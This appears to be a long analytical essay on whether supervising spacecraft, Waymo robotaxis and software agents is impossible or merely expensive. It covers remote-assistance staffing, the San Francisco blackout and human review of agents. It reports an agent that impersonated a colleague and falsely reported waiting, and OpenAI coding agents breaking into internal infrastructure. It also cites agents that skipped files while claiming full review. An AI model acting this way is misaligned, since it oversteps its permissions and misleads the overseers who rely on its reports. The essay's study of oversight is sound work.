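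About 84 round trips would have fit into those five months, so NASA spent most of the time working out what was wrong and how to fix it. The delay was tolerable because NASA lost data but the probe was not in danger, so the available time was probably years, compared with a loop time of two days.

Some faults must be corrected sooner than that. Voyager 1 has to keep its antenna pointed at Earth, and if it drifts too far, commands may no longer reach it. Its computers can therefore switch to backup thrusters by themselves. According to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026), the network failed to detect the probe on 18 and 19 October 2026, and the signal returned on 20 October before engineers had sent any commands to investigate. They found that the probe had switched thrusters, but did not yet know what had caused the silence. This automatic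 response resembles the safe mode of other spacecraft.

People also make carefully planned changes to Voyager 1. Its power supply weakens by about 4 watts a year, so in September 2026, after months of preparation, engineers switched from three devices to others that use less power. They had to switch all three at once because the devices help keep the probe warm.

The probe's data stopped again on 14 November 2026, four days before the light-day milestone, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). Its radio signal was still strong but carried no information. Engineers were still looking for the cause on 27 November, according to Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026). Dodd, who also manages the Voyager project, expected the data to return but warned that "we can't do anything fast".

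This supervision may end for lack of money before distance makes it impossible. Running the two Voyagers costs about $5–7 million a year (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*), and NASA has said it will review how it extends old missions. If NASA stopped paying, the probes would be unsupervised even though commands could still reach them.

### Seven minutes that cannot wait

Landing on Mars is a much better example of something people on Earth cannot supervise as it happens. When Perseverance arrived on 18 February 2021, it entered the atmosphere at about 19,500 kilometres per hour and reached the ground about seven minutes later. Its signals took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth, so by the time controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the surface for about four minutes.

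More staff or antennas would not have helped, and a spacecraft falling through an atmosphere cannot pause to wait for instructions. Controllers in orbit around Mars would have received the signals in time, but would have had only seconds to react to some faults.

People did most of their supervising before the descent. They chose the landing area, tested the equipment, and marked dangerous ground on a map made from orbital pictures. On the way down, the spacecraft found its position by comparing its camera's view with the map, then steered for the safest spot it could reach. No person could veto or undo that choice, so for a few minutes the spacecraft was a fully unsupervised agent. But its only job was to land, engineers had studied the area for years, and nobody could be hurt there.

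Engineers supervised the rover more closely once it had landed. They spent two weeks checking its systems before they let it move, and its first drive covered about 6.5 metres.

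## What does it cost to supervise a fleet of robotaxis?

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, usually drives within range of a mobile network, so a message can reach a person in a fraction of a second. People could supervise most of what it does, and the main question is how many supervisors a company will pay for. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, has published enough figures to roughly estimate the cost.

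In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though some of the fleet is always parked or charging. Each week the cars drove over four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides.

The fleet has grown since then. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported 4,000 vehicles in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) put the distance at 50 million miles a quarter, or about 3.8 million a week. That is slightly less than in February, although the two figures may not count the same miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported about 357,000 rides a week in California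 alone in September. The latest public staffing figure is still from February, and at that ratio of assistants to vehicles, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 assistants on duty.

### What remote assistants can and cannot do

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies to ask how their remote assistants work. Most described a similar job. At Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, assistants can give a truck only information or advice, according to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If no assistant answers, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

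According to Waymo's reply to Markey, its assistants work from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, and software passes this to a free assistant with the right training. The assistant might check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path round an obstacle, which usually takes seconds. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, can reject the advice, and resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies.

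Tesla is the main exception. Its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, but only as a last resort and only if the car is almost stationary when they take over. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

Remote assistance is therefore a limited kind of supervision. An assistant can approve or correct a decision that the car flags, but nobody watches for mistakes that the car does not detect.

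A person is also too slow for some decisions, even with a good link. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad. If someone in the United States watched a car continuously and needed 1.5 seconds to react to a hazard, the car would start to brake 0.15 + 1.5 + 0.15 = 1.8 seconds after the hazard appeared. At 17 miles per hour, it would travel about 14 metres in that time.

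That was the speed of a Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica, California. The car braked by itself but could not avoid the collision, and the student reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the remote assistant then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Delay, secrecy and a wrong answer

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies refused to tell him how often people intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, though it said that requests per mile had fallen over time. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026, but it did not disclose the total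 number of interactions. Without such totals, outsiders cannot work out how close a company's staff are to being overloaded.

The companies were more forthcoming about delay:

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Motional | 300 from car to person, 80 from person to car |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) |
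| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. An overseas centre adds a fifth of a second to the round trip, which hardly slows an assistant who takes several seconds to study a picture and answer. Waiting for a free assistant can take far longer.

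The senator also worries about Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its assistants and do not need a US driving licence. He asked federal regulators to investigate the industry's practices and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

His report also questions the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore unsafe advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt.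 Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus illegally.

The assistant was in Michigan and the car was standing still, so distance and delay are unlikely explanations. A more basic weakness is that a car asks for help when its software is uncertain, which is also when the software is least able to tell that the answer is wrong. A second assistant could check answers about school buses, at extra cost.

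People also supervise the cars afterwards by changing their software, but that has not solved the problem either. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update how their software handles school buses. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a new investigation covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after Waymo said it had completed the update, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

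### How many cars can one person handle?

The number of machines that one person can supervise at once is called the fan-out. Robotics researchers estimate it as

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then has to spend on it. Suppose a car drives for 26.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of a person's time, so it needs help once every 27 minutes. While it drives, the person can help 53 other cars, so the fan-out, the most cars one person can handle, is 54. With 43 cars, the person is busy for 43/54, or about 80 per cent, of the time. The 26.5 minutes and 30 seconds are invented figures, because the companies do not publish the real ones.

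The formula assumes that requests arrive one after another, that the assistant switches between cars instantly, and that they answer equally well throughout a shift. In practice, requests arrive irregularly. If each assistant had a fixed group of 43 cars, a simple queueing model puts the average wait at more than a minute, even though the assistant would be idle for a fifth of the time. Waymo largely avoids this wait by having a shared pool of 70 people answer requests from the whole fleet. Someone is nearly always free, and the same model puts the average wait at well under a second.

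A pool of supervisors works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but much less well if hundreds of cars run into the same problem at once.

### Two prices for the same fleet

If an assistant's time costs $30 an hour, Waymo's arrangement costs about 9 cents a mile. Keeping seventy assistants on duty around the clock takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, which costs about $350,000, spread over four million miles.

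Paying someone to watch each of the 3,000 vehicles around the clock would cost about $15.1 million a week:

| Vehicles per person | People on duty | Cost per mile | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 70 | $0.09 | $0.88 |
| 10 | 300 | $0.38 | $3.80 |
| 3 | 1,000 | $1.26 | $12.60 |
| 1 | 3,000 | $3.80 | $38 |

The actual cost may be lower for the staff in the Philippines, but managers, offices and the crews who retrieve stranded cars would add to it. The cost in the last row could be lower, since nobody has to watch a parked car. If the cars average 15 miles per hour and people watch them only while they are moving, the cost falls to $2 a mile, or $20 a ride.

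Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but later relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

Closer supervision of robotaxis is expensive but not impossible, since a company could pay for any of these four arrangements. Waymo uses the cheapest. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the other three would prevent.

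About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, over roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, close to the value that US transport officials use, those deaths cost about 16 cents a mile. So even if robotaxis were as dangerous as human drivers, and a watcher could prevent every death, the benefit would be far below the cost of supervision, whether that is $3.80 a mile or $2. Preventing injuries and damage would add to the benefit, but the total would have to be more than ten times higher to justify even the $2 cost.

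The real benefit of a remote watcher is probably smaller. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers had in the same areas. A watcher would also be too slow to prevent some of the remaining crashes. One watcher per car is therefore hard to justify when the cost is compared with the loss prevented.

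The case for a few more assistants is much stronger. Having one assistant for every 10 vehicles instead of every 43 would add 29 cents a mile to the cost and would help mainly on unusual days.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases they also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

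Traffic signals began to fail at about noon. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble with the failed signals for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and people took longer to answer them. Some cars stood at intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

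Such a service can fail quickly if cars need help more often. Suppose each car now sends a request every 5 minutes and an answer still takes 30 seconds. The fan-out, the number of cars one assistant can handle, falls from 54 to 10. Each assistant still has 43 cars, which is 4.3 times as much work as one person can do.

The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new requests. An assistant who answers two requests a minute takes 21.5 minutes to help all 43 cars once. In that time, each car drives for 4.5 minutes, waits for 16.5 and gets help for 30 seconds. At any moment, about 33 of the 43 cars are stopped and waiting, even though the assistant is working constantly.

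The real surge affected only part of the fleet. Waymo says 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. If all 829 had been there at once, each sending a request every 5 minutes, they would have needed 83 assistants. The rest of a 3,000-car fleet would have needed another 40 at the normal rate. The 70 people on duty would have had about 1.8 times as much work as they could handle. The true request rates are secret, but under these assumptions a surge in less than a third of the fleet would have been enough to overwhelm the staff.

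Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo, citing trade secrets, at first refused to say how many cars had stalled. Waymo later disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In over 96 per cent of them, the car drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic.

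#### Ambulances, fire engines and a busy hotline

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance and delayed it by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Waymo cars also obstructed buses or trams in at least seven incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.

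Between about 3 and 8 p.m. the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted more than two and a half hours in total, most of it spent on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

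The city admits that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. It identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before, and thinks it missed many more.

The 5 p.m. backlog explains only some of the problems. At 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge, the first firefighters to reach the substation had to move a Waymo car out of the way themselves. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

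The 9 cents a mile includes neither the city's spending on dispatchers and firefighters nor the risk to the patient waiting for the ambulance, who was not a robotaxi customer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that first responders in such cities are effectively subsidising driverless cars.

### More staff or more autonomy?

Waymo mainly responded by making its cars less dependent on people. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and had not adapted them to a larger fleet. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. It also set up an alert for surges in such requests, gave its hotline staff more training, and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

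This was arguably a better remedy than hiring more assistants. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the rule for crossing one is simple enough to set in advance. Having 300 assistants on duty instead of 70 would cost about $60 million more a year at $30 an hour, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. People also make mistakes, as the assistant in Michigan did. A blackout can also disable mobile networks, a possibility Smith raised before Waymo had explained what went wrong, and then no number of assistants could help. A car that can cross a dark intersection by itself can keep going whether the network is down or the assistants are busy.

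People still supervise a car with more autonomy of this kind. They choose the rule it follows when traffic lights are out, decide where that rule applies, and can revise it, much as NASA's engineers revised the limits on how the Perseverance rover steers.

But a rule for dark signals does not help with other problems, and the next emergency may be an earthquake or a flood, with debris on the road and police officers waving cars through. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) said in August that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. The school bus incidents that followed the recall show that a software fix may not work the first time.

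Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have problems. Smith suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so the order in which assistants free them matters. He wants a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition, the stable stop a driverless car makes when it cannot continue, because some of these cars stopped in live traffic lanes.

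Koopman's remedy is to match the number of cars on the road to the number of people available to help them, which requires neither more staff nor more capable cars. Zoox, one of the seven companies that Markey questioned, says it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. With a fan-out of 10 cars per assistant, Waymo's 70 assistants could have looked after 700 cars. A company that limits its fleet loses fares, but it loses little on an evening when the city is advising people to stay at home. It has to act early, though, because cars that are already stuck cannot drive to a depot. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

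More autonomy was therefore the right remedy for the dark traffic signals, but some jobs can only be done by people, such as answering a fire dispatcher's call or fetching a car that will not move. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with each company's fleet. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised for the disruption at a hearing in March 2026 but would not disclose its ratio of assistants to cars or say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

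## Are software agents unsupervised because they have to be?

A stop command can almost always reach a software agent in a data centre, and the agent can usually wait for an answer. Nothing breaks if it pauses before sending an email or changing a database, so for most of its actions its owner can decide how long a person has to respond. Whether a person supervises it therefore depends mostly on cost.

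Many organisations do have people supervise their software agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems already in use or on trial. Of the 60 builders who said how long their agent could run by itself, 68 per cent allowed at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The teams that the researchers interviewed set such limits deliberately, because they valued reliability more than autonomy. Of those who answered a question about speed, 66 per cent could accept a response time of minutes or longer, and some teams processed requests in batches overnight.

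The 2025 survey drew its respondents largely from the researchers' networks and events. Agents now work alone for much longer, so the 68 per cent figure may be out of date. The survey still shows that an agent can be useful even if a person intervenes every few steps.

People often have time to notice when an agent goes wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it.

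Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who looked at the run during its 22 minutes could have stopped it.

### Where people really are too slow

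Some software, such as software that defends a network against attackers, has to meet a deadline that its owner cannot move. According to the security company CrowdStrike, criminals who broke into a network in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to get from the first computer to another, and the fastest took 51 seconds. A person on duty could respond to the average attack in time, so a company with nobody working at night has chosen not to pay for a night shift. But nobody could investigate an alarm and respond to it in 51 seconds.

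People can still decide beforehand what a defending agent may do in those seconds. The owner might let the agent disconnect a computer from the network on its own, since that is usually easy to reverse, but require approval before it wipes one, which may not be. Attackers could exploit this by setting off false alarms until the agent disconnects something important. The owner might therefore exempt certain machines from automatic disconnection, such as those that run a hospital's equipment, and accept a slower response there.

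Conversation also moves too fast for a person to approve every sentence. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed needed their agents to respond immediately, and some of these agents spoke to people by voice. But an agent can put a caller on hold while a person approves a payment or the cancellation of an insurance policy.

### What checking costs inside AI companies

AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone else, and their staff already struggle to keep up. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. That ratio is within Davenport's guess that a person can stay in the loop with fewer than ten agents, but even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees use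 agents to help, and the share of agent sessions spent managing and checking other agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent in six months.

Supervision also slows the company's work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 per cent of the delays in Anthropic's agent sessions occur because an agent is waiting for a person. These agents evidently can wait, but the company loses output when they do.

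People could read everything the agents produce, but it would be expensive. If the reading takes half a working week per non-technical employee, a company would need one extra reader for every two of those employees. As a rough upper estimate, this would raise the group's wage bill by about half if the readers earned the same. Few companies would pay that much, and a reader who had not set the task would be worse at judging the result.

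The median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. That figure excludes supervision. A reviewer who earned $100 an hour would cost $800 for an eight-hour day, a third as much. The agents still need people, and in October they completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

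The pace of growth may be a bigger problem than the daily price. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its estimate on the value of the AI that researchers use. If the work of reviewing also doubled every month, a team of ten reviewers would have to grow to 640 in six months. No company could recruit and train people that fast, but a company could add agents more slowly.

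People at OpenAI still supervise at a higher level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post with the same main title as the November one, describes researchers running several agent sessions at once, while people set priorities and decide whether to pause or deploy a system. This supervision did not prevent a serious failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's coding agents broke into its internal research infrastructure over links that were working normally. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, a way of training models, for two weeks.

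Outsiders have little way of knowing how closely these companies watch their agents. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company has begun to publish figures on how well its staff can oversee agents and intervene in what they do, and it plans to give independent evaluators access to check the figures.

### What reviewers catch

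A company can pay for a review and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to oversee a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks, code with an error that an automatic check caught on two, and code with a "silent" error that passed the check on the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

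Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39 per cent. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than rely on the automatic check, but often they only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants ran a test that revealed the error but misread the result.

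Participants were also usually confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 failures. The time they spent on a task was a better guide to whether they had caught the silent error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time went on fixing the error.

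A review is worth less when the reviewer catches fewer errors. If the clerk who checks an agent's orders caught 39 per cent of the bad ones instead of half, the loss at which a $2 check breaks even would rise from $4,000 to about $5,100.

The experiment does not show how often people would catch errors in other work. The tasks were short exercises with planted errors, and participants fixed between 8 per cent and 75 per cent of the silent errors, depending on the task. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort. Results also varied with experience. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Some participants accepted code they could not fully follow, which may be a different problem from a lack of time.

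#### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Reviewers' time would go further if they saw mainly the cases an agent got wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. The researchers accepted answers above a confidence threshold and counted the rest as sent to a human reviewer.

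The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rh*

where *r* is the share of cases that people review, *a* is the share of unreviewed answers that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. But to meet a reliability target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6 per cent reviewed. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better indicator of which answers were wrong, so its unreviewed answers were right more often. By the formula, about 84 per cent of them were right, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4.

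Both arrangements scored well above 76 per cent in the test. Chatrath and colleagues required 95 per cent statistical confidence that the true figure was above the target, so a system that only just reached the target did not qualify. Another system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only five different confidence values in all its answers, and it could meet the target only if people reviewed every case.

No human reviewers took part in the study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90 per cent of reviewed cases would end up right. GPT-5.4's arrangement would no longer qualify if the true figure were below 80.5 per cent, and Sonnet 5's would no longer qualify below 67.7 per cent. The coding experiment gives some reason to worry about errors that look plausible, though programmers checking code may do better or worse than clinicians checking records.

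A target of 76 per cent is also low for medical work. At a target of 85 per cent, every system needed people to review more than 90 per cent of its cases, partly because the reviewers were assumed to be wrong a tenth of the time. Even so, selective review saves much less when the required reliability is close to what the reviewers can achieve.

### Tired reviewers and lost skills

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Users who are asked for permission again and again gradually stop reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. They also want the job finished, which gives them a reason to let the agent continue when they should stop it. Over time, people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the skills they need to judge it.

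Mitchell and colleagues trace this argument to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch for failures and take over. But people lose skills they do not practise, and their attention wanders when little happens. Better automation gives operators less practice and leaves them with the hardest cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

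Mitchell and colleagues warn that training an AI model on people's approvals could make errors harder to spot. They suggest that if tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will produce more output of that kind. They have not measured this possible feedback loop.

Their evidence that people lose skills comes from a review of other studies, many of which concern chatbots or older kinds of automation. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment supports part of the case. People who often used agents were no better at catching silent errors than people who rarely did. Attention also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so the true difference may be much smaller. A single session also cannot show whether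 people lose skills over months.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy, most of which take up somebody's time:

| Remedy | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add friction | Reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's | Slower decisions |
| Ask for fewer decisions | The agent presents related changes together, after software has checked the routine points | People find errors later |
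| Monitor the reviewers | The company plants known errors and watches for falling review times | Workplace surveillance |
| Keep skills up | Staff regularly do the job without AI | Lost output |
| Limit fatigue | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | More staff |
| Change the role | Reviewers gain nothing from approving, and have no volume targets | More staff and less output |

Approval fatigue is therefore largely a matter of cost, since a company can hire more reviewers and give each one fewer requests. Monitoring reviewers needs care because good reviewing can look like idleness, and a company that rewarded visible activity would penalise its most careful reviewers. In the coding experiment, participants spent 62 per cent of the time not typing when they fixed a silent error, and 43 per cent when they missed it.

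Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that people evaluate what a search engine finds, but are asked to authorise an agent's actions as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

The coding experiment is a little more encouraging. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent errors in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. They ran about as many checks as before but interpreted them better, though some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks. Their confidence remained just as poor a guide. Still, the result is a reason to tell reviewers promptly what they have missed, which planting known errors would make possible.

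Another objection is that people will have fewer errors to catch as developers learn to build agents that reliably do what their users want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. If agents do become that reliable, the rule for pricing reviews would call for fewer reviews, because each would prevent less loss on average. But Bainbridge's problem would get worse, because reviewers would hardly ever see an error and would be badly out of practice when a serious one came.

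### Cheaper supervision and what it gives up

An owner can greatly reduce the work of supervising an agent by asking people to approve only actions that are hard to undo. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" took 98 actions, but only two, renaming the account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. A supervisor who had to approve only those two would have had very little to read, and would probably have refused the first. The approval has to come before the action because, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they arrive after the change that matters or receive the wrong evidence.

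This approach misses mistakes that build up through harmless-looking steps. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error was usually an early wrong decision or invented fact, and a later request based on it might look reasonable. Somebody also has to decide which actions are hard to undo. Reading a confidential file changes nothing on the computer, but if the agent then quotes it to an outsider, nobody can take the information back.

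Delayed review lets people choose when to check an agent's work. The agent can hold its finished work until a supervisor has a free hour and do something else in the meantime. This delays the result, and a large batch may tempt the supervisor to skim. Alternatively, the agent can act at once and leave a record for later, which avoids the wait but helps only if someone can repair any damage. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did little monitoring while an agent was running and relied more on reviewing its work afterwards. Later review is often good enough for code that nobody has released yet.

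Random sampling works best for errors that repeat, like the purchasing agent's forty bad orders. If a clerk checks a random tenth of the orders and catches 39 per cent of the bad ones in that sample, the chance of catching at least one of the forty is about 80 per cent, assuming each check is independent. If there were only one bad order, the chance of catching it would be about 4 per cent. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combine sampling with a second AI model that scores each answer. Experts review the low-scoring answers and a random selection of the rest, so they have some chance of finding errors that the second model missed.

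A second system can also do all of the checking for a fraction of a person's wages, but it may rely on the same information as the first and make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite research in which coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agents claimed to have reviewed everything or did not disclose that they had skipped files. In other research they cite, agents did worse when nothing looked wrong, as people did in the coding experiment. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91 per cent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent.

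Checks are more useful if they draw on evidence other than the agent's own reports. A checker that read the company's staff directory would have found that "Alex Turner" was the wrong account, while one that read only the agent's reports would have found that the agent was waiting for a reply. People still have to test the checker from time to time, so it reduces but does not remove the need for human attention.

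#### Predicting what a person would say

In the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, proposed a more ambitious way to save people's attention. For every decision, the system predicts what a person would say if asked, and usually acts on that prediction. In a small, random share of cases, it asks a person, follows the answer, and learns from any difference between the answer and its prediction. The system must not be able to predict which cases will go to a person, because otherwise training would reward accurate predictions only in those cases.

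The saving can be large. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each review costs $2, reviewing every action costs $20,000 a day. If the system consults a person about only 1 per cent of them, the same budget pays for 100 reviews at $200 each. A reviewer could spend hours on a case or discuss it with a colleague, and would be less likely to tire because there would be far fewer requests. The system's predictions would then be based on careful judgements, so they may be better than the hurried approvals they replace.

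The owner gives up the chance to veto the other 99 per cent of actions. If the agent attempts one disastrous action, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody will be asked about it, and then the only protection is an accurate prediction. Predictions are likely to be worst in unfamiliar situations, where the system has few human answers to learn from. They also reproduce people's mistakes. A system trained to predict the participants' decisions in the coding experiment would have approved most of the silent errors.

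Christiano's method therefore suits frequent decisions whose mistakes are small enough to learn from. For payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, an owner could still require a person to approve each one. In the "Alex Turner" run, that would have meant asking for approval at most twice in 22 minutes.

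## When does a high price amount to impossibility?

Paying someone to watch every robotaxi would cost far more than the crashes it could prevent, so a company might say it "can't" do so. This use of "can't" is common and rarely misleads anyone. But if a high enough price excuses a company from supervision as fully as a physical limit like the speed of light does, the difference between costly and impossible supervision may not matter much.

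### Hard and soft constraints

Philosophers who write about political reform face a similar problem, because critics often dismiss a proposal as infeasible when they mean that it is expensive or unpopular. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. They propose one test for whether an option is feasible at all and another for comparing the feasibility of different options.

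Silva (2019) explains in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* that each test has its own kind of constraint. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule an action out. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and other people's motives, make success less likely, but people can overcome them. For example, the speed of light is a hard constraint on steering a Mars rover live from Earth, while the wages of the people who watch robotaxis are a soft constraint.

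An agent's own motives do not count as a constraint on what is feasible. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, imagine a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Going is still feasible, because he would probably succeed if he tried. Likewise, night supervision is feasible for a company that could hire a night supervisor but would rather not.

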